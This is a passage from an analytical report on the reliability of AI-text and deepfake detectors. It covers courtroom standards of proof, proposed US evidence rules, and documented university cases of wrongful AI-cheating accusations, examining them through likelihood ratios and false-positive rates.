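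The two uses also depend on different error rates. A flag is strong evidence of fakery if the false-positive rate (FPR) is low, while an unflagged result is strong evidence that an item is genuine if the false-negative rate (FNR) is low. The likelihood ratio for an unflagged result is FNR / (1 − FPR). If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, this ratio is 0.1 / 0.99, so an unflagged result cuts the odds of fakery to about a tenth. If the detector catches only half of fakes, the odds fall only by about half. A forger can also run several versions through a detector and submit one that passes, in which case the unflagged result is not evidence that the item is genuine, regardless of the detector's published error rates.

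### Standards of proof as cost ratios

A standard of proof is a minimum probability, so it implies a ratio, r, of how bad a wrongful finding against someone is to how bad a wrongful finding in their favor is. Most civil cases use "more likely than not", a probability above 50%, which implies that the two errors are equally bad (r = 1), as it does in university hearings. The criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", has no official number. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If ten wrongful acquittals are exactly as bad as one wrongful conviction, r is 10 and a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least r / (r + 1) = 10/11, or about 91%.

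These standards apply to the whole case, but they can be converted into standards for a single exhibit by assuming that the exhibit decides the case. If a prosecutor's only evidence is a video, a jury that mistakes a genuine video for a fake frees a guilty person, and a jury that accepts a fake convicts an innocent one. The first error is treated as one tenth as harmful as the second, so a 9% chance that the video is fake is enough to acquit. If the defendant's only evidence is an alibi video, the harms are reversed, and the jury should disregard the video only if it is at least 91% likely to be fake.

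The table applies this to a detector that catches 90% of fakes, assuming 1,000 genuine exhibits for every fake. The last column gives the number of genuine recordings a tester would have to run without a false flag to confirm the ceiling.

| Who offers the exhibit | Cost ratio | Probability of fakery needed | Likelihood ratio needed | FPR ceiling | Clean test needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 9% | 100 | 0.9% | 330 |
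| Either side in a civil case | 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.09% | 3,300 |
| Criminal defendant | 10 | 91% | 10,000 | 0.009% | 33,000 |

The same detector could therefore be accurate enough to cast doubt on a prosecutor's video but have an error rate a hundred times too high to discredit a defendant's. The earlier 0.09% ceiling for court evidence used a cost ratio of 10 but assumed that about one exhibit in a hundred was fake.

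### What one flag proves

Suppose a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags a recording. The likelihood ratio is 90, so if the odds of fakery were 1 to 1,000 before the test, they are 90 to 1,000 after it, a probability of about 8%. Among a million genuine recordings and 1,000 fakes, the detector would flag 10,000 genuine ones and 900 fakes, so about eleven flags in twelve would be wrong.

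If an expert told a jury only that a detector "is wrong 1% of the time," the jurors would probably think that a recording it flagged was 99% likely to be fake. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

The result depends heavily on how common fake exhibits are. A flagged exhibit has a 48% chance of being fake if one exhibit in a hundred is fake, and an 83% chance if one in twenty is. Nobody has measured the true proportion. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked federal judges whether any litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording in their court as a deepfake. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said yes. The survey counts challenges, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and includes genuine items that were wrongly challenged.

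A challenge to a video's authenticity somewhat raises the odds that it is fake, but less than it may seem to, because a party facing a genuine and damaging video also has a reason to challenge it. Legal scholars call the advantage of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake the "liar's dividend".

Law professor Ed Cheng argues that courts need no special rule for forged recordings because, if forgeries become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the witness who presents them. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the committee, replies that forgeries would fool many jurors before their expectations adjusted. He adds that general distrust would apply equally to genuine and fake videos, so it would not help anyone tell them apart.

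Some detectors report percentages that assume starting odds without stating them. An article in *The Legal Intelligencer*, which Capra quotes, criticises tools that report, for example, an "86% likelihood that this video is a deepfake" without considering whether file compression or unusual lighting could explain the score. If the developer also calibrated the tool on a test set in which half the videos were fake, 86% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 6. At starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability of fakery would be 0.6%. An expert witness should therefore report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the judge or jury, who know the rest of the evidence.

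### Admissibility and the vendor's benchmark

A high error rate counts against detector evidence in federal court but does not automatically exclude it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering expert testimony must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and reliably applies reliable principles and methods to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges factors to weigh together when assessing a method: whether it can be and has been tested, peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

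Some states, including New York and Illinois, instead apply the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires that specialists generally accept a method. That test could be harder for detectors to pass. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose *Forbes* article Capra also quotes, reports that NIST and several independent evaluations found no detection method reliable on its own across types of content. He prefers to examine the phone or computer that made the file.

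A vendor's benchmark can help with several of the *Daubert* factors because it tests the method and supplies an error rate. But that rate applies only to the detector version and kind of material tested. The last part of Rule 702 concerns the case at hand, where the exhibit may be a video filmed on an old phone and sent through two messaging apps. A benchmark of clean studio recordings provides very little information about the false-positive rate on such a file.

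The sample may also be too small. If a vendor tests 1,000 genuine recordings and gets no false flags, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. With a 90% catch rate, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as about 300. At starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability that a flagged recording is fake could be as low as 23%, which falls short of "more likely than not".

The opposing party may be unable to check even that. The head of the federal defenders' office in Idaho told the committee that vendors often do not disclose their training data or how they validated their systems. The court might then not know whether it can assess the system's reliability.

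### Tests on realistic images, speech and video

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) presents an image test that is closer to courtroom conditions than most benchmarks. The researchers generated images with 42 modern systems from descriptions of real photographs, so a detector could not succeed by recognising typical AI subjects. The hardest part of the test contains 60,000 real and 70,000 generated images that closely match in content and quality. The researchers also altered copies of the images with up to five kinds of processing each, such as compression, blurring or colour changes.

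On the hardest processed images, the best conventional detector in its original form had an area under the curve of 0.550, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector the researchers had retrained on their own data scored 0.752.

If the scores of real and generated images follow two bell curves of equal width, these figures can be converted into rough likelihood ratios. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the retrained detector would catch about 9% of generated images, for a likelihood ratio of about 9. The other detector's ratio would be about 1.6. If the starting odds that an image is fake were 1 to 1,000, a flag from either detector would leave the probability below 1%.

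Much of the difficulty comes from image processing. After retraining, the detector DIRE scored 0.973 on the ordinary test images and 0.779 on processed versions. Gushchin and colleagues found that processing harms detection mainly by increasing false positives on real images. A false positive is the worse error for a party whose genuine photograph has passed through several apps before reaching court.

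Speech detectors can fail in the same way. In one collection, the detector that Zhou and Wang examined flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech as fake. Even if it also caught every fake there, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.27, which is almost no evidence that a recording is fake.

For video, Capra's memo includes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard took 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora, removed the watermarks with a free tool and asked three chatbots whether the videos were AI-made. Grok failed to identify them as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermarks left in, the failure rates were 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini.

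Chatbots are not dedicated video detectors, and 20 videos is a small sample. But lawyers and litigants can easily ask one about an exhibit, and its answer would offer almost no protection against fakes. Even if Gemini never flagged a genuine video, a "not AI" answer would reduce the odds that a video is fake by only about a fifth.

The alternative to a detector is often a person's judgment, which may be no better. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article which points out that the federal rules leave authenticity to judges, juries and cross-examination, and therefore depend on people's ability to tell genuine media from synthetic media.

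### What courts have relied on

The best-known case is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs submitted videos that appeared to show a witness, Geri Haas, giving testimony. In September 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that two of the videos were deepfakes and dismissed the case as a sanction.

Kolakowski relied mainly on what she could see and hear. Another exhibit contained a genuine recording of Haas, and the person in the suspect videos had a different accent, rhythm and choice of words. The voice was monotone and the mouth movements did not match the speech. She also noticed a looping video feed, according to EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence. At a hearing in June, one of the plaintiffs said some witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not reach them.

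The video's metadata then undermined the plaintiff's explanation. She blamed Haas for the video, but her account depended on AI features that Apple introduced with iOS 18 for the iPhone 15 Pro and later. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that the metadata recorded an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. In early November, the judge refused to reconsider the dismissal, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

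Capra calls this one of the worst deepfakes ever, so the judge did not need a detector. She remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to analyse them. A detector might have helped with those, but a false positive could have led to a wrongful finding of fakery and ended the plaintiffs' case.

In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, that nobody had properly authenticated one side's videos, which appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority noted that a person with technical skills had had custody of the videos. It also held that furniture matching the real room was not enough to authenticate them, because deepfakes often build on real footage. Judge Singas objected in dissent that the other side had no evidence of fakery, and that the ruling could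 require an expert in video authentication whenever someone "cries 'deepfake'".

If Singas is right, the ruling will increase demand for detectors to authenticate real videos. The detectors' weaknesses would then harm people with genuine evidence. A parent might be unable to prove abuse because they could not afford an expert or because a detector wrongly flagged their real video.

Capra's memo describes five other rulings from 2026. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, a man alleged that the state had convicted him with AI-altered police body-camera footage. The court found that he had brought some claims too late and others in the wrong kind of action, so it did not decide whether the footage was fake. In the other four cases, the challenge to the evidence failed:

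| Case | Disputed item | What the court relied on |
|---|---|---|
| *DeMissie v. Ford*, Nevada | Video of a confrontation with casino security | Its own viewing, a police administrator's declaration and a forensic analyst's report |
| *United States v. Martinez*, California | Wiretap recordings | The government's ability to authenticate them, leaving the defendant to argue fabrication to the jury |
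| *State v. Amyda*, Iowa | Video of sexual abuse | Circumstantial evidence, and the lack of any evidence of fakery |
| *Burnley v. Valentin*, Virginia | Audio of a phone call | A witness who knew the speaker's voice |

None of these rulings rested on a detector's score. The closest thing to one was the analyst's report in *DeMissie*, which called the footage authentic "to a high degree of professional certainty", a phrase that includes no error rate. The plaintiff pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage but offered nothing to rebut the report. Capra is more critical of *Burnley*, because a good voice clone can fool people who know the speaker.

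An undetected forgery can do serious harm. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, a judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction. Brinsa (2026) cautions in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced the evidence.

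### Proposed Rule 707 on AI output

A party can avoid Rule 702 by offering a machine's output without an expert. For example, a paralegal might upload a recording to a detector, print the result and testify only to taking those steps. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output.

The committee took public comment on a first version from August 2025 to February 2026. The US Justice Department thought existing rules were adequate, while the Idaho defender argued that they leave a gap when a machine does an expert's work. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, called the proposal too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

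The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action for now in its report of 17 May 2026, but included a revised draft. The draft would ordinarily require a party offering AI output to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". Some commenters had suggested that unbiased validation tests could be enough, which would make independent benchmarks more important and vendors' own benchmarks less so. The draft covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which seems to include detectors.

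In June the committee's parent body sent Rule 707 back for further study. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

### Proposed Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

Federal Rule 901 currently sets a low bar for authenticity. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, and a witness who recognises a voice or place is usually sufficient. Draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps for alleged deepfakes. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated at least part of the item. If the challenger did, the judge would admit the item only if the party offering it showed that it was more likely than not authentic.

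Whether a detector's flag could satisfy the challenger's step depends on how likely the exhibit was to be fake before it was tested. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a flag alone gives an 8% probability of fakery if about one exhibit in a thousand is fake, which should not be enough. If one in twenty is fake, the probability rises to 83%. Capra has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and poorly synchronised sound. Brinsa lists eight of these facts, and a detector's score is not among them.

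At the second step, a judge could still consider a score from a detector that failed Rule 702, because judges deciding whether evidence is admissible are generally not bound by the rules of evidence. The score could influence whether a jury sees the video.

The second step treats admitting a fake and excluding a genuine item as equally bad in every case, because the draft does not distinguish between prosecutors' and defendants' evidence. If a judge thought a defendant's alibi video was 60% likely to be fake, the draft would exclude it, even though a 40% chance that the video is genuine would be far more than a reasonable doubt if the video decided the case. A prosecutor's video that was 40% likely to be fake would go to the jury, which should not convict on it alone. A higher bar for excluding a defendant's evidence would fit Blackstone's ratio better.

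The committee has worked on deepfakes since 2023. In 2025 it decided to keep the draft rule ready for quick use instead of publishing it, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In the survey, 5 of the 15 judges who had dealt with deepfake challenges wanted an amendment, compared with 55% of the other judges, though 15 is a very small group. Capra estimated that a rule published for comment in spring 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. The committee postponed the question again in May 2026.

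At the committee's October meeting in Boston, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the latest models' output from authentic media. Brinsa treats Anderson's view as a prediction and notes that the panel also included independent experts, among them Dartmouth forensics researcher Hany Farid. If Anderson is right, the likelihood ratio of a flag will fall towards 1, and courts will have to rely on how a file was made and who has kept it.

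### Steps in Canada

Canadian courts face the same two risks. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, October 2026) describes new, non-binding guidance for judges. The guidance warns that parties may present fakes as genuine or attack genuine evidence as fake, and it tells judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, not on speculation. One of its examples is *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology is improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

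Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November.

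## What went wrong in the documented misuses of text detectors?

Courts have hardly relied on detectors so far, but universities and publishers have acted on their results since 2023. Some of the resulting accusations collapsed, and others are still in dispute. To understand a case, a reader needs to know what the tool was built to do, what people used it for, which of its errors they ignored and what other evidence they had. In most of the failures, people used a tool that could not do the job, treated a screening score as a verdict, turned a cut-off into a rule, or gave the accused person no real way to contest the result.

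### Tools that could not do the job

OpenAI released a free text detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that the detector caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI measured these rates on a "challenge set" of English texts, which were presumably difficult, so the detector may have done better on ordinary essays.

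At those rates, an AI-written text was only about three times as likely to be flagged as a human-written one. If AI wrote a tenth of the essays in a class, 24% of the flags would have been right. Acting on those flags would have been worthwhile only if a wrong flag did at most about a third as much harm as a missed AI essay. An unflagged result was even weaker evidence, cutting the odds of AI writing by only about a fifth.

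On the detector's page, OpenAI told users not to make it their main basis for a decision. The page listed the detector's weaknesses, including poor performance on texts under 1,000 characters and in languages other than English, and confident mistakes on writing unlike its training data. Readers of the page could work out from this how little a flag meant. OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

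In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his animal science students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written the work, according to Inside Higher Ed. ChatGPT had no established error rates for this use. The instructor then told the class that everyone would get an "X", for incomplete, and that those he judged guilty would get a zero.

ChatGPT is built to produce a plausible reply to whatever a user types. In 2023 it had no record of other people's conversations, so it could not check whether it had written an essay. Its "yes" also could not be treated like a detector's flag, because nobody had measured how often it gave the same answer about human writing. If it answers "yes" equally often for human and AI text, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer provides no evidence of which kind the essay is.

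Some news articles reported that seniors had failed the course and could not collect their diplomas, but Texas A&M University-Commerce denied this. It said that some students received a temporary grade of X, that the instructor had since cleared several of them, and that several others had chosen to write a new assignment.

Better evidence existed from the start. Google Docs timestamps cleared at least one student, who got an apology, according to a *Rolling Stone* article archived by the AI Incident Database. The article also quotes the fiancé of a student in the class, who said two other students had admitted using ChatGPT earlier in the semester. The university mentioned one admission. These admissions don't show that the method worked, because if several students had used ChatGPT, an instructor who picked names at random might also have found one of them.

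### A screening score used as a verdict

Turnitin's detector, unlike ChatGPT, is built to detect AI text, but Turnitin warns against relying on its result alone. Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, while it was using the detector, and about 90% of them related to AI. These figures come from internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC.

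The documents record about 6,000 cases, not students, and about a tenth of the cases had nothing to do with AI. Some of the others may have begun with an invented reference or an instructor's suspicion. The report's summary overstates this by saying that ACU used AI technology to accuse about 6,000 students.

ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused. She said that ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

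These figures are hard to reconcile with the documents, whatever the true total. If only 10% of referrals were unrelated to AI and those cases made up half of the confirmed breaches, at most about 20% of referrals led to a confirmed breach. Another 25% were dismissed, so more than half would have ended some other way. Either the AI share in the documents is too high, or many AI referrals ended in something like an informal warning or turned out to involve a different breach. The dismissal rate does not show how many accusations were wrong, because some of the dismissed students may have used AI and some of those ACU found responsible may not have.

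Broadley said ACU immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin alone, but Bergin reports that emails and other documents show staff regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. In one case, the detector had highlighted 84% of a paramedic student's essay. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

ACU asked students for evidence instead of gathering its own. Integrity officers requested handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories, a practice Broadley says has ended. The paramedic student sent dozens of pages before the university cleared him.

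A long inquiry can also harm a student who is eventually cleared. One nursing student waited six months, during which her transcript showed "results withheld", and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job. The 10% ceiling calculated earlier for inquiries that always reach the right finding falls to 1% if a six-month inquiry harms an innocent student ten times as much as a missed AI-written essay harms others.

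ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 because it found the tool ineffective. According to its internal documents, it had known of problems for more than a year.

UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, describes a student whose hearing lasted about five minutes. The only question was why the student's writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student says that staff admitted in the hearing that the technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation the following week. If the account is accurate, staff doubted the detector before the hearing and could have looked for other evidence first.

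### A cut-off used as a rule

*Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* reports that some Chinese universities use commercial detectors to screen theses. A flag could simply prompt a supervisor to read the thesis more carefully. But some students can lose their degrees if their thesis scores above 20%. With a cutoff like this, the score decides the case without a supervisor's judgment, so the 0.1% ceiling for accusations applies.

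A pass mark also gives a false impression of precision. If the score is the share of the text flagged as AI-written, as Turnitin's is, a thesis scoring 21% might fail because of conventional wording in the methods and literature review, while one scoring 19% might pass with a conclusion written entirely by AI.

Students can also get a mostly AI-written thesis under a detector's limit by disguising just enough of it. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* tested a program that repeatedly rewrote the highest-scoring passage of a document until the whole document reached a chosen score. With a target of 30%, the average score of 50 long documents was 30.5%. The paper used research detectors, not the commercial products that universities buy, but the weakness comes from averaging scores over passages.

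The paper reports that some of the providers whose detectors screen theses also sell rewriting that lowers the scores. These companies can therefore profit from their own false positives. An honest student with a score of 25% may have to pay to have their own prose reworded, which makes the thesis less their own work. A dishonest student can buy the same service, so the score depends partly on who paid.

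A detector score can leave out a lot of evidence, as in the case of the Renmin University professor whose research was flagged. Three years of fieldwork normally produce notes, dated records and people who remember meeting the researcher. These are much better evidence of who did the research than the predictability of the prose, but someone who checks only whether a score is above a limit will not see them.

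### No real way to contest the result

The best-documented case of a student winning in court is Orion Newby's. Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in New York in August 2024 and joined Bridges, its support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. On 7 November he handed in an essay for a world history course after working on it with a Bridges tutor, according to Marber's ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026).

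Newby's professor gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had given it a score of 100%, which is the share of the text flagged as AI-written, not the probability that AI wrote it. The professor wrote that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student", according to Newsday. The professor also wrote in the report that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing program with AI features, but Newby says he mentioned grammar help from a tutor.

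Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and both gave a 0% chance that AI wrote it. Newby sent these results to Adelphi's academic integrity officer. On 3 December the officer notified him that the professor had found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be unable to register for courses.

The next day the professor emailed Newby. He had assumed that the integrity office would study the file and make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default. He advised Newby to write back that AI had not written the essay. The office had treated the professor's report as the finding, so it is unclear whether anyone independently weighed the evidence before the penalty. Newby appealed on 5 December. Two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty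 had reviewed the report and considered its evidence sufficient.

The workshop was a light penalty, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. The family sued in July 2025, and Newby's mother told Newsday that they had spent six figures on legal costs.

On 28 January 2026 the judge, Randy Sue Marber, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She called the finding and the rejection of the appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason" because the professor's email had undermined the charge. She also found that Adelphi had broken its own rules by denying Newby an adviser, that the officer had not considered the two other detector results, and that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not meaningful.

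In such cases a New York court decides only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules, so Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or who wrote the essay. The missing adviser and the flawed appeal would have been just as serious if Turnitin's score had been correct. But CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI to cheat.

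The ruling came from a state court, though people often report it as federal. Newby brought his case in the New York State Supreme Court in Nassau County, which despite its name is a trial court, under a state procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies and private universities. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) traces the mistake partly to a popular list that puts the case under "federal cases". GradPilot sells essay-checking software and so has an interest in these disputes, but the court's own decision confirms that this was a state case.

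The results that the officer did not consider could have changed the outcome. Suppose that AI wrote a tenth of the essays in the course and that Turnitin's flag had a likelihood ratio of 90, as in earlier examples. The probability that AI wrote Newby's essay would be 91%. Now suppose that each of the other two detectors catches 70% of AI text, wrongly flags 5% of human text and errs independently. Their two unflagged results would reduce the probability to about 50%, and Adelphi's code required a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a violation must be more likely than not.

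The real reduction would probably be smaller, because detectors tend to miss the same texts. An accused student can also try many detectors and submit only the favourable results, though nothing suggests that Newby's parents did. An official could reasonably have considered the results and given them little weight, but Marber found that this officer had not considered them at all.

### A case the university won

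The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, for using AI in an August 2024 exam. The instructions for the eight-hour exam banned AI tools. The four professors who graded it became suspicious because his answers did not match his earlier writing and included ideas the course had not covered. They entered the exam questions into ChatGPT and found near-identical examples and phrasing in its answers, including several exact matches, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025).

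In a 35-page response, Yang denied using AI, and he chose a formal hearing. An advocate represented him, and both sides presented exhibits and questioned witnesses before a panel of five. Yang objected to an AI-probability score included in the evidence. As Brown reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026), the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It pointed to Yang's irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing.

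The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion in February 2026. A federal judge had dismissed a separate suit in October 2025, finding that Yang had received due process through notice, an advocate, a full hearing and an appeal. The dismissal was without prejudice, so it does not by itself prevent him from suing again. Some of his other lawsuits were still open in February.

Neither court decided for itself whether Yang had used AI. The state court asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, and the federal court asked whether the process was fair and the decision reasoned. The graders' comparison with ChatGPT was also a kind of detection, and nobody had measured its error rate. Two people answering a standard question can use the same examples, although they are less likely to match word for word. The panel only had to find that Yang had more likely than not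 used AI, even though the expulsion also ended his legal right to stay in the United States as a student.

### Lawsuits that have not settled anything yet

GradPilot's tracker lists six US lawsuits over accusations of AI cheating. Besides Newby's and Yang's, it had found these four by mid-2026, all in federal courts:

| Lawsuit | What the accusation rested on | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
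| *Harris v. Hingham* (Massachusetts high school) | Teacher's judgment | Early order refused; final outcome unconfirmed |
| *Rignol v. Yale* | GPTZero flag | Early order refused; pending |
| *Doe v. University of Michigan* | Instructor's judgment | Early order refused; pending |
| *Kato v. Palo Alto USD* (California school) | Turnitin score of 76% | Pending |

The early orders were preliminary injunctions, which a court can grant before deciding a case. A court that refuses one has found that the student did not show enough to get immediate help, not that the student cheated.

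Thierry Rignol was taking an executive business degree at Yale when his professors noticed unusually long and elaborate answers on his final exam, according to Government Technology's *Yale Student Suing Over Accusation of Improper AI Use*. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* summarises his complaint, in which he says that GPTZero flagged the exam and that the university pressured him to confess. He also alleges discrimination based on his French nationality.

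Yale suspended the EMBA student for not being sufficiently forthcoming during the investigation, not for using AI, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*. The suspension could therefore stand even if he proved that GPTZero was wrong, though his argument that a false flag led to everything else could also succeed. In November 2025 the judge paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case, Steele (2025) reports in *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*.

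In the Michigan suit, a student with obsessive compulsive disorder and anxiety says the university mistook her formal, meticulous style for AI writing and denied her accommodations during her appeal. The suit does not name any detector. According to The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*, her complaint quotes a public post in which the instructor said grading had made him "paranoid" about AI.

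She also objects to how the university tested her work. EdScoop's *U. Michigan student accused of AI cheating sues for discrimination* quotes her lawyers' claim that it relied on AI comparison texts generated from her own outlines and content. No court has ruled on her claims. If that one is true, the comparison proves very little, because a chatbot given a student's outline will produce something like her essay even if she wrote it herself. In Minnesota the professors gave ChatGPT only the exam questions, so a match there was much stronger evidence. If she is right, a university can make the same mistakes without a detector.

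### Writers and editors

An editor can reject a writer without giving a reason or hearing the writer's side. In October 2026, NPR reported in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that ghostwriter Sally McGraw had submitted a sample for a book proposal. The prospective client emailed her that several AI detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word and believes she lost the job because of the flags. The client confirms she ran the checks but says she chose another writer for experience and fit.

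Nobody outside the dispute can tell how much the flags mattered or whether they were wrong. The weight of several flags depends on how many detectors the client tried and whether those detectors tend to make the same mistakes. McGraw could have offered drafts or notes as evidence, but she decided not to press the issue because the job was minor.

The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed submissions. Clarke does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but he told NPR that some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He also said that a suspicious submission should end in "rejection, not an accusation".

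The false-positive rate a magazine can tolerate depends on what it does with the submissions its detector flags. Suppose that AI wrote half of the submissions and that the detector catches 90% of those. If losing a human story is five times as bad as reading an AI one, the magazine can tolerate a false-positive rate of up to 18%. If it publicly accuses the writers it flags, and a false accusation is 99 times as bad as reading an AI story, it can tolerate a rate of up to 0.9%.

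But quiet rejection hides the detector's mistakes. A writer who gets a standard rejection has no reason to send drafts, and the editor never learns that the flag was wrong. If the writer's habits trigger the detector, it may block every story they submit. McGraw could answer the charge only because the client told her about it.

She now also avoids em dashes and certain words for fear of being flagged again, and she sometimes leaves out commas so that her prose looks less regular.

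### What publicised cases cannot show

These cases are a selected sample, so they cannot show how often detectors are wrong. The news rarely covers people who confess after a correct flag, or wrongly accused students who quietly attend a workshop or whose families cannot afford a lawyer. GradPilot's tracker lists six lawsuits for the whole United States, while ACU alone recorded thousands of misconduct cases in a year.

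Headlines are even less informative about a detector's accuracy because they also depend on how many papers it checks. If people had written all of the first 65 million papers that Turnitin checked, a false-positive rate of only 0.004% would still have led to 2,600 wrong flags, enough for years of news stories. A detector with a much higher false-positive rate, used only on one small campus, might never make the news.

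Even a complete list of disputed flags would not give an error rate, because most disputes end without anyone establishing who wrote the text. The Texas student with Google Docs timestamps is an exception. So is William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis. According to GradPilot, GPTZero flagged his work, and he cleared his name in 2023 with his document's edit history. Both students had proof only because the software they used had kept a record of the writing process.

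## Can review and corroboration make up for a detector's errors?

Universities, vendors and researchers commonly advise treating a flag as only a starting point. Turnitin's vice-president of AI told Times Higher Education that detection "should serve as a kick-off to a conversation" between teacher and student. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* advises instructors never to rely on a detector's result alone, and the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says the university has processes to limit the harm from false positives. A Boise State committee's *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* went further and rejected detector results even as supporting evidence. Treating a flag as a starting point works only if the later checks make different mistakes from the detector.

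### Requiring two detectors to agree

The cheapest way to check a flag is to run a second detector. Suppose two detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% catch rate, their errors are independent, and a university acts only if both flag a text. The false-positive rate falls to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and the catch rate falls to 81%. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, flags would be correct 47.6% of the time if the university relied on one detector, and 98.8% of the time if it required both.

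The gain shrinks quickly if the detectors tend to flag the same human texts. Let φ be the correlation between their false flags, which is 0 if the flags are independent and 1 if both detectors always flag the same texts. With a false-positive rate of f for each detector:

joint false-positive rate = f² + φ × f × (1 − f)

At f = 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint rate from 0.01% to 0.11%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.31%. Even a weak correlation multiplies the joint rate because f² is so small.

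The next table shows total harm per 1,000 items, counting each missed AI item as 1 unit. It uses the same illustrative base rates and cost ratios as before. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.1 on both human and AI items.

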